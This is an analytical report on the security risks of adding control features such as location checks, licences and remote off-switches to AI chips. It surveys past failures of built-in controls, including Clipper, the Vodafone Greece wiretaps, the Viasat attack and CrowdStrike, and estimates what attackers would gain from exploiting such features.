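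TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025, is harder to repair. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News also reports that two other attacks on trusted execution environments had appeared weeks earlier.

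The team extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers classed as trusted. These keys let the researchers pass attestation while running AI work on an unprotected Nvidia GPU, without having to break into the GPU itself. A dishonest data-centre operator could do the same, receive a developer's decryption key and read the model's weights.

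On the day of disclosure, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigation, because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel does not plan to issue one either, according to SC Media.

The companies' position is consistent with what they had promised. A remote attacker cannot attach a device to a memory slot, but a data centre technician or a state that controls the building can. These are among the attackers that a developer renting someone else's machines most wants protection from.

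TEE.fail also weakens one of the more attractive ideas for verifying workloads. A verifier that needs to repeat part of a training run could promise to keep the developer's weights in a TEE on the verifier's own servers, so that its staff could not read them. If the verifier is a foreign government, or an international body infiltrated by one, the developer would be relying on the TEE to protect its weights from people with physical access to the servers, and TEE.fail defeats that protection.

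### The case that control hardware could protect secrets

Supporters of control features can reply that the same hardware would make theft harder. A location check needs a protected identity key and a way to prove which firmware a chip runs, and a developer can use both to decide which machines receive a model. NVIDIA describes a system that pulls encrypted models directly into protected memory, so they are never readable on a disk or in transit. An employee who copied the storage could not read the models without the decryption key. Petrie and colleagues claim a similar benefit for flexHEG.

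Companies have begun to attach rules to models that tie their weights to approved hardware. One example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips, so it can show how the rules would work but provides little evidence of whether they would withstand an attack.

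Location checks might add to ordinary attestation, which identifies a chip and its firmware but not where the chip is. A developer who could also check whether a chip was near an approved data centre could withhold the decryption key if it wasn't. That would help against a thief who had moved the hardware or was using stolen keys in a distant laboratory. It would not stop a corrupt technician at the approved site, and a ping-based check is too coarse to distinguish the site from a warehouse across town.

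Stronger encryption can also reduce performance. On servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but it removed the encryption on the links between the GPUs to improve performance. A control feature that encrypted all traffic between chips, as flexHEG might, would involve the same trade-off between security and performance, and the operator might be unable to turn off the encryption for a demanding job.

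Control features that do not inspect the workload are the easiest to combine with confidential computing. A location check, for example, can run alongside it without interfering, provided that the chipmaker keeps the check's code away from the GPU's memory, and a developer may gain more from the shared hardware than the check puts at risk. Workload verification conflicts with confidential computing because a strict verifier needs to see data that confidential computing is meant to hide from all outsiders. A designer can reduce the conflict by having a monitor inside the chip examine the data and send out only a yes or a no. This removes most of the risk of leaking data through the reports and leaves little in the records. But the monitor still has to read the weights to reach its answer, so anyone who took control of it could read them too.

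## Attacks on and failures of built-in controls in other technologies

No public report describes an outsider using a control feature in an AI chip against the chip's owner. The closest case is TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access to a server bypassed the attestation meant to show that the server can be trusted. This record is weak evidence of safety, because no maker is known to sell an accelerator that needs a licence or can be disabled by command, so attackers have had little to attack. Telephone networks, satellite modems, cars, office computers and phones have had comparable controls for years, and some have failed badly.

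### Access built for authorities

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police with a warrant decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold one share of a copy of that key, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit package containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police who intercepted the call could take the serial number to the two agencies, combine the shares to get the chip's key, and use it to decrypt the key for that call.

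The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a package that had a valid checksum. But it did not have the sender's own key, so it could not check whether the package really contained the key for the call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that a user could try packages until one passed, which took about 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, attempts. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not use the package to decrypt it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) calls this a very low barrier even for 1993. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a card from the National Security Agency, without seeing the classified design.

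Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against kill switches, but the flaw Blaze found mainly helped users escape the control, as a smuggler would want to. It did not let outsiders listen to calls. The danger to users came from the agencies' database of keys, which Blaze calls "a very attractive target", though nobody is publicly known to have broken into it. The system also never grew large enough to be much of a test. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. The product sold for over $1,000, and the government had promised to buy many units itself.

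CAIS Action Fund argues that ping-based location verification is unlike Clipper because it needs no new hardware, cannot read what a chip is computing and is not a classified programme. The comparison is indeed poor for pings, but it fits a remote disable command better, because the security of every chip then depends on secrets that an authority holds. It also fits strict workload verification better, because that gives an outside party access to private data.

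In Greece, intruders used access meant for the police. Ericsson's telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, can copy a customer's conversation to a police line. Operators normally start a tap through separate management software, which keeps a list of requests that an auditor can compare with the taps running. Vodafone Greece had not bought this option, which would have cost millions of dollars to activate, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). But Prevelakis and Spinellis established in *The Athens Affair*, from parliamentary testimony and company documents, that a routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the call-copying software on the switches.

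In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders planted rogue software in three of Vodafone's switches, and in October they planted it in a fourth. The software, about 6,500 lines of code, started taps directly, without going through the management system, and sent copies of the calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It hid itself from technicians and could turn off the command log. The intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister, several of his ministers and an employee of the US embassy.

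Nobody noticed the rogue software in Vodafone's network for more than five months. Then the intruders updated it and accidentally blocked some text messages, which triggered an error report. Vodafone removed the software as soon as it had isolated it, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost or destroyed several records that investigators needed. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, investigators still did not know who was responsible.

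The Vodafone case in Greece is the clearest precedent for abuse of a control feature, and Vodafone had never even used the feature. A chip maker might similarly build one design for every market and leave the licensing circuit or monitor switched off where no law requires it. The Greek case suggests that switching it off gives little protection against an intruder who can change the privileged software around it. The audit procedure did not help either, because it relied on a system that the intruders had bypassed.

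However, the intruders could already alter the software of a working telephone switch, so they might have managed to write the call-copying function themselves. The built-in function saved them work, though Prevelakis and Spinellis do not estimate how much. The attack would also have been harder on AI chips, because a GPU's root of trust rejects firmware that lacks the maker's signature, whereas technicians could patch the Ericsson switches while they were running.

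Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build in access for court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, breached the systems that hold wiretap requests at several companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the intruders stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered requests. The copied information could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

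Estimates of how many companies the intruders breached have grown. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports breaches at no fewer than nine major US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The count had reached about 80 providers in the United States and abroad by December 2024, and *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) puts it at hundreds of companies.

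There is only mixed evidence that the Salt Typhoon hackers got in through access built for the police, though people often cite the case as proof that such access lets spies in. A senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems were one target among several and not necessarily the way in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, the intruders had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap system. They would have found call records to steal even if the wiretap law had never existed. But a phone company holds its list of wiretap requests only to carry out wiretaps, and a registry of AI chips would likewise be a collection of secrets held only to carry out a control.

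T-Mobile largely escaped. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a data centre in Washington state and cut its cable. An owner of chips with a dead-man's switch could not safely leave a cable cut for long if the chips received their licences through it.

The authority's own systems can also fail. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. In March the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders got past the FBI's defences by using a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. The system held records of whom surveillance targets had been in contact with, and personal information on people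 under investigation, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’*. In its notice to Congress, the Justice Department did not name a culprit or say exactly what the intruders took. An organisation running a chip registry or licence service would probably have less experience of defending secrets than the FBI.

### Remote management used as an off-switch

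Satellite broadband companies manage their customers' modems remotely. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder used this remote access to knock tens of thousands of modems offline in Ukraine and other parts of Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which lets staff connect to a private network from outside, and moved from there to the part of the network that manages modems. The intruder then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to connect. Most of the affected modems disappeared from the network within about 45 minutes.

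A factory reset would restore an affected modem, but Viasat could not repair all of them quickly over the air. Within five weeks, it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

Outside researchers dispute part of this account. Valentino, writing in Aerospace America, reports that the security researcher Ruben Santamarta took apart one of the affected modems, found only "garbage" in its main memory and concluded that the attackers had installed software designed to erase it. Viasat says it found no evidence of tampering with the modems' firmware. In both accounts, the intruder entered through the VPN appliance and reached the modems through the management network. Santamarta and others say the appliance belonged to Skylogic, a subcontractor that ran the network for Viasat, so the modems' owners depended on the security of a company that many of them had probably never heard of.

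A disable command for AI chips should be harder to abuse than Viasat's management channel, because a chip would check the signature on each command, while the modems accepted commands that came from the right part of the network. But an intruder who gained control of the signing key or the system that signs commands could still disable chips, as the Viasat attackers disabled modems.

The attack also shows the value of fail-open design. It cut the satellite link to 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but they kept generating power in automatic mode, according to the company's statement on EVWind. EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports that reconnecting 95 per cent of them took until 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack. If the turbines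 had needed a new licence over that link every 14 days, those still cut off after two weeks would have stopped.

Cars provide a small but close parallel to a remote disable command. Some American dealers who sell cars on credit install a device that can block the ignition if the buyer stops paying. In 2010, Wired reported that a former employee of Texas Auto Center, a dealer in Austin, had used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The drivers had done nothing wrong, and the dealer at first took their complaints for mechanical faults. The attacker needed only a working password, and the dealer stopped him by changing its passwords.

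In March 2026, attackers used a similar function on a much larger scale against Stryker, an American medical technology company. According to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*, they probably gained access to the company's console for Microsoft Intune, a service for managing office computers and phones, and reportedly used its built-in remote wipe to erase the company's devices. They therefore needed no malicious software to do this. The security company Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a group linked to Iran.

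The number of devices wiped is uncertain. Handala claimed more than 200,000, but *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports only thousands, and an article reposted by Fixed Intel gives nearly 80,000. The wipe function served Stryker itself and was not imposed by an outside authority, but the attack shows what someone can do with one captured administrator account when a single person can order a drastic action. CISA later advised organisations to require several administrators to approve such actions, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026). Quorum signing applies the same idea to signing keys.

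An attack on the Iowa company Intoxalock that same month is the best precedent for a dead-man's switch. US courts order some people convicted of drunk driving to fit a breath-testing lock to their car's ignition. The lock needs regular calibration, every 25 to 30 days for some drivers in Connecticut (CT Mirror, 2026). After a cyberattack on 14 March, Intoxalock could not complete calibrations, and drivers who were due for one could not start their cars, even though nobody had sent the locks an order to stop. The company had paused some of its own systems as a precaution, and a licensing authority that suspected an intruder might well do the same.

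The service came back after eight days. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that the attack stranded thousands of drivers, which is more plausible than the figure of about 150,000 in Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage*. Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* makes clear that 150,000 is the number of people who use the device daily. Even if every driver had an appointment every 30 days and waited until the last day, an eight-day outage would strand only 8/30 of them, or about 40,000 people. Longer intervals or earlier appointments would reduce that number further, just as early renewal of chip licences reduces the number of chips an outage affects.

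### Stolen signing keys

In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and published some of what it stole, including two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Within days, researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft's rules made an exception for old drivers.

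The stolen keys were for Windows software. Nobody has publicly reported a theft of the far more powerful key that signs Nvidia's GPU firmware, which may mean the company guards it better. Still, the theft shows that a competent chip maker can lose signing keys, and that an expiry date helps only if devices enforce it. A chip that kept accepting orders signed with an old key, to avoid cutting off owners who were slow to update, would have the same weakness as Windows.

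A leak from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, was harder to repair. In 2023 a ransomware group published files stolen from the company. The security firm Binarly, which later found the incomplete repairs in Supermicro's servers, discovered that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys that affected more than 100. Boot Guard makes the processor check the computer's first firmware against a key whose fingerprint the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the hardware. MSI therefore had no practical way to replace a leaked Boot Guard key in machines it had already sold.

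An attacker with the leaked MSI keys still has to get altered firmware onto a victim's computer, so the leak did not endanger every MSI owner at once. A leaked key for a remote disable command would be more dangerous if the chips were already set up to receive commands. Permanent keys are a particular concern because Petrie's off-switch relies on one, although his design does not accept shutdown commands. If a chip with a permanent key did accept them, someone who stole the key could shut the chip down, and the owner's only lasting remedy would be to block the commands.

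### Failures without an attacker

The largest shutdown in this history was an accident caused by CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software runs in the Windows kernel, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a new data file for detecting attacks. The file made the software look for a 21st input when only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

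CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many machines could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had set the software to install new versions late as a precaution, but that setting did not cover data files.

A control feature that runs on a privileged processor and reads messages from outside could fail in the same way. Checking signatures would not prevent this, because the faulty file did come from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's customers could recover by starting a computer in a restricted mode and deleting the bad file, which owners of controlled chips might not be able to do.

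A device can also stop working without receiving a faulty update. On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because a certificate in their software had expired. Oculus, which Facebook owned, could not send a repair in the usual way because the expired certificate had also disabled its update system. The next day, Oculus released a fix that owners had to download and install themselves.

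The expired certificate acted as an off-switch that Oculus had not meant to build into its headsets. A licensing authority would also have certificates to renew, and forgetting to renew one could disable the chips it licenses, just as an attack on the licence service could. If the chips also needed a valid licence to install updates, owners might be unable to install a fix.

### Apple's phone locks

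The iPhone is a good counterexample for advocates of control features. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts Clipper with the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's phones and laptops that it calls "highly reliable". CNAS wants governments to fund similar mechanisms for AI chips, so it has reason to choose a favorable example, but Apple's record compares well with most of the others here. More than a billion people use iPhones, and nobody is publicly known to have used Apple's own authority to disable them in large numbers.

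Apple introduced Activation Lock, the iPhone's closest equivalent to a disabling feature, in September 2013 to make stolen phones hard to resell. If the owner has turned on the Find My service, anyone who erases the phone needs the owner's Apple password to set it up again, which the phone checks with Apple's servers. In the following year, iPhone thefts fell by about 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco, according to figures officials released in 2015. Other causes may have contributed to the decline.

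Attackers have abused the function that lets owners lock a lost phone remotely. In May 2014, attackers who had obtained the Apple passwords of some iPhone users in Australia locked their phones and displayed a message demanding money. In 2019, a researcher published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several generations of iPhone. Apple could not fix the flaw with an update. Exploiting it requires physical access to the phone, so it is more useful to thieves than to remote attackers.

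The design limits the harm from both kinds of failure. Each owner holds the password for their own phone, so an attacker with a stolen password can lock only that owner's devices. A phone that is already set up doesn't need Apple's permission to keep working, so if Apple's activation servers failed for a month, people would only be unable to set up new or erased phones. A dead-man's switch lacks both protections, because one authority licenses every chip and working chips need regular license renewals.

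NVIDIA draws a similar distinction, saying that phone functions such as remote wipe are no model for a GPU kill switch because they are optional and the user controls them. This is a fair description of Activation Lock, but iPhone owners cannot turn off the check that allows only Apple's signed operating system to start. A thief with Apple's signing keys might be able to do great damage. Apple's success in protecting those keys is evidence that a company can run a compulsory, centralised control for more than a decade without a known disaster.

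Apple's Activation Lock is weaker evidence that a government agency or contractor could run such a control. Apple designs the chip, the operating system and the update service, and its business suffers directly if its customers' phones fail. CNAS concedes that makers do not typically design commercial mechanisms of this kind to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Chip smugglers are such attackers, and the measures needed to defeat them, such as permanent keys and features that the owner cannot turn off, would make a control feature less like Activation Lock.

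### The cases by type of failure

| Type of failure | Case | Known scale | Closest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users escape the control | Clipper chip, 1994 | A laboratory finding; few products sold | A smuggler defeats a location check or licence |
| Intruder uses access built for authorities | Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | About 100 phones, four switches | Abuse of a dormant monitor or disabling circuit |
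| Theft of records that support a control | Salt Typhoon | Wiretap systems at several US companies, within a campaign against hundreds | Theft of a chip registry |
| Breach of the authority itself | FBI surveillance network, 2026 | Not published | Breach of a registry or licence service |
| Intruder sends harmful commands | Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Takeover of the system that signs disable commands |
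| Intruder sends harmful commands | Stryker, 2026 | Thousands of devices or more | The same, through one administrator's account |
| Former insider sends harmful commands | Texas Auto Center, 2010 | More than 100 cars | Abuse by staff of the authority or chip maker |
| Devices stop when a service fails | Intoxalock, 2026 | Thousands of drivers, eight days | An outage of the licence service |
| Theft of signing keys | Nvidia certificates, 2022 | Two certificates | Forged software or orders |
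| Theft of signing keys | MSI firmware keys, 2023 | More than 100 products | Theft of a key that chips cannot replace |
| Faulty update | CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | A mistake in compulsory firmware |
| Forgotten expiry | Oculus Rift, 2018 | Headsets worldwide, about a day | An authority's own certificate lapses |
| Limited failures in a widely used control | Apple's phone locks, since 2013 | Individual owners' accounts; several phone generations with a permanent flaw | A lock that the chip's owner controls |

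## What makes a control feature attractive to attackers

An attacker choosing a target has to weigh what it is worth, how many devices one success would reach, what the attack would cost, how likely detection is, and whether the attack could bring in money. A simple formula combines these:

*expected gain* = *p* × *N* × *v* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *N* is the number of chips reached, *v* is the value to the attacker of disrupting each chip, and *C* is the cost. The cost includes the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the harm that would follow. That harm might be prison for a criminal or retaliation for a state.

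### What an idle chip costs

For a shutdown, a first estimate of *v* is the rent the chip would have earned. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, shutting down 100,000 chips would cost their owners $7.2 million a day in lost rent, and shutting down a million would cost $72 million.

Current rental prices depend heavily on the generation of chip. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, though advertised prices differed (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Late-November prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were about three to four times that transaction price (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

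| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | 100,000 chips idle for a day | A million chips idle for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $3.00 | $7.2 million | $72 million |
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $66 million |
| H100, advertised median | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $85 million |
| B200, implied | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $228 million |
| B300, implied | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $260 million |

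The Blackwell rows are more relevant to a future control feature because it would go mainly into new chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Blackwell has largely displaced the H100, and the B300 alone makes up most of the computing capacity that Nvidia sells.

The rent on disabled chips can understate the loss from an attack. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. In a market that tight, a customer whose chips stop may find no replacements and lose business worth far more than the rent. But a company whose training run resumes after a few days has mostly lost time.

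An attack that is less likely to succeed can be more attractive if it reaches enough chips. A B200 stopped for ten days would lose about $2,285 in rent. A 1 per cent chance of stopping a million B200s for that long therefore amounts to about $23 million in expected damage, compared with $2.3 million for a 10 per cent chance of stopping 10,000.

However, an attacker does not always gain as much as the owner loses. A saboteur might count the owner's entire loss as a gain, but an extortionist gains only the money he can collect, and a spy usually gains nothing from idle chips.

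### How many chips one success could reach

A few companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. It last estimated the total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so an attacker who took control of a feature in every Nvidia chip could reach the equivalent of roughly 12 million. Stealing Nvidia's firmware signing key could give an attacker similar reach. If one authority signed orders for every maker's chips, someone who stole its key could reach nearly all of them.

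A new feature could also spread quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that pace held, the chips sold in any 12 months would make up 60 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that period (1 − 1/2.5). A feature that every maker added to its new chips would cover most of the world's AI computing power in about a year. Ansari cites an older estimate that wide enough deployment would take four years, after 18 months to four years of development.

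Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. These companies can afford large ransoms, although they also have the money for good security teams.

Large sites matter most to an attacker who can reach only one. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, due in 2028, should have about 2,263 megawatts available for computing equipment, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will hold the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s and cost $58 billion. At the H100's transaction price, a full shutdown there would cost about $120 million a day.

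The Chip Security Act would expose far fewer chips to attack than these totals suggest, because it covers exported chips and most of the data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States.

### States that want to slow a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states have a motive to stop rivals' AI chips from working. It argues that if one state raced to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the result. Those rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. Since every major power can expect this, none can safely race ahead. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

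One proposed sequence of increasingly drastic actions begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as making GPUs fail more often, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. The next steps are physical attacks on the same sites and then wider hostilities.

An off-switch would interest such a state because it could stop a data centre without a missile strike or any deaths, which would make retaliation less likely. It would also work on chips buried deep underground, as long as they still had to receive orders or licences. An attacker who controlled the authority's decisions could choose which chips to stop and perhaps restart them later, which would be useful in negotiations. Stopping a few chips at a time might be mistaken for ordinary hardware failure. In a country with a small power grid, suddenly shutting down many chips at once could also disrupt the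 electricity supply.

States would have a motive to sabotage rivals' AI projects even without an off-switch, and Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is already relatively easy. A state with easier ways to disrupt a rival's project would have little need to steal a well-guarded key. But an off-switch could let an attacker disrupt many sites at once, while most other forms of sabotage have to be repeated at each site.

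The same paper recommends features that such a state could exploit. It proposes chips that stop working without regular authorisation, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and it suggests "joint off-switches" that rival powers would control together. But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI companies cannot realistically protect their model weights and research from a superpower. If a licensing authority is no better protected, a superpower could break into that too.

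*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff based on sabotage largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out non-state groups, yet vulnerable enough for rival states to observe and disrupt. A control feature is unlikely to meet both conditions, since a key that one state steals can leak to criminals.

If only exported chips had the feature, a foreign state could not use it to shut down the largest data centres, which are in the United States, but data centres in allied countries would be exposed. A treaty that put the feature in every chip would expose the American sites too.

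### States that want information

An intelligence service would usually prefer the chips to keep running. Its gain depends on what it can learn and for how long, so it has reason to avoid prompting an investigation. A registry of chips or a monitor that can read model weights would attract it more than a disable command. Spying can also prepare for sabotage, because a saboteur first needs to know which chips matter, and a registry would help identify them.

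Some intelligence services have the resources to compromise chips before anyone buys them. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because physically attacking thousands of chips one at a time is impractical. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging would affect an entire production run. Inserting one would be expensive and take years to produce results, which rules out most other attackers.

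### Extortion groups

To extort money with a disabling feature, a group has to convince someone that it can stop the chips and that payment will prevent or reverse this. A group that had stolen the key to a remote disable command could prove it can stop the chips by stopping a few. With a dead-man's switch, a group would instead have to lock up the licence service and demand payment before existing licences ran out.

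Criminals who used a control feature to disable chips could demand a large ransom. If 100,000 B200s stopped for ten days, the lost rent would be about $228 million, and a ransom of only 2 per cent of that would bring in $4.6 million. But the group would have to collect before the authority changed its keys or restored the service from backups. A shutdown on that scale would also attract far more police and intelligence attention than an attack on a single company, so some criminals would prefer other targets.

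A thief with a key that signs licences might earn more by selling licences to smugglers than by targeting lawful owners. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. If the owners of 140,000 H100s paid a tenth of each chip's rental value for a licence, the thief would earn about $340 million a year. Lawful owners would lose nothing directly from these sales, which could draw criminals away from them. But they could still suffer if the authority replaced its keys in response and some of their chips missed the change.

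### Insiders

An employee of the authority or the chip maker may already have access that an outsider would spend months trying to get. That raises *p* and lowers most of *C*, though the insider is more likely to be caught because few people could have carried out the attack. Fear of punishment is a weaker deterrent when the insider is coerced or acts out of anger, as the former car-dealership worker who disabled customers' cars in Texas may have done.

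Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use "well-placed or extorted insiders". In their example, a researcher at an American AI company visits an adversarial country, where officials pressure the researcher to reveal secrets before leaving. Someone who helps run a licence service could face the same pressure. A state that recruits an insider combines its own resources and motives with the insider's access.

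### The authority that holds the keys

The lawful key holder already has access. It can use the control feature with almost no technical effort and is almost certain to succeed technically, so only law, politics and self-interest restrain it.

Kellerman argues that letting the United States track and disable the world's AI chips would give it enormous coercive power. He borrows the idea of "weaponized interdependence" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who hold that a state controlling a hub in an economic network can use it against others. In August 2020, for example, the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of chips made abroad with American technology, which seriously disrupted Huawei's supply. A disable command would go further, because it would affect chips customers had already bought and installed.

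Kellerman also discusses false rumours that the American F-35 fighter contains a kill switch. The many allied air forces that fly it do, however, depend on the United States for maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, all of which Washington could withhold. Owners of AI chips likewise depend on American companies for updates.

His essay concerns an early version of the Chip Security Act, which left room for a kill switch. The criticism now applies better to proposals for licences and disable commands. Ansari makes the same point about those proposals, calling the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical. He also warns that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and that large AI companies could capture the regulator and use it against smaller competitors.

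If a government disabled its country's chips abroad, foreign customers would have a strong reason to buy from another supplier. Kellerman expects American leverage to fade if China develops good alternatives, and using that leverage would probably make it fade faster. During a war, though, a government might care much less about future sales.

### AI that finds and exploits flaws

AI models are changing the resources needed for an attack. The most closely studied example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the skill of finding a software flaw from that of writing an exploit for it.

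Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one of the institute's simulated networks, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. Skill at multi-step attacks matters here because an intruder usually has to cross several systems to reach a signing service.

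The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

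If the largest gain is in exploiting known flaws, the most dangerous period is between a flaw becoming public and owners installing the fix. For server firmware, this can last for years. Limiting access to the best models delays attackers only briefly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones in these skills. Its polls detected no rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although such polls would miss most attacks on data centres.

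Chip makers can use the same tools, and they can start first. Nvidia can search its own source code, which outsiders don't have, before it sells a chip. This advantage lasts only as long as the maker can issue fixes. Engineers who build a feature permanently into silicon must find every serious flaw with the tools available at the time, but attackers can try again with each new AI model for as long as the chip is in use.

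### What makes the target less attractive

A feature that only reports information offers little to a saboteur. A location check cannot stop a chip, so *v* is close to zero for anyone who wants a shutdown, however many chips respond to the check. The check has some value to a spy who wants the registry, or to someone who wants to make an honest owner look like a smuggler. It would become much more attractive to attackers if regulators later required chips to stop working after a failed check.

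A state may also hesitate to disable chips that its own companies use. If those companies rent computing power abroad, a forged order to disable every chip would also disable the ones they rent, unless the attacker could target particular machines.

An attacker can usually shut down chips this way only once, because the maker would then repair the flaw, the authority would change its keys, and owners would block the channel if they could. The attacker therefore has reason to wait until a shutdown would be most valuable to them, perhaps during a military crisis or the last weeks of a rival's training run. Years without an incident would be weak evidence that nobody had found a way in.

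Some attacks still work after defenders learn of them, such as those that exploit flaws in silicon. An attacker who disrupts a licence service by flooding its network connection reveals no secret method, and can try again after the service recovers.

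## Whether the added risk exceeds that of ordinary firmware

Attackers can take over AI servers that have no control features, so the danger of a control feature is the risk it adds. Some features add little risk and others add a great deal. Much of the public argument is confused because one side is talking about location reporting and the other about an off-switch.

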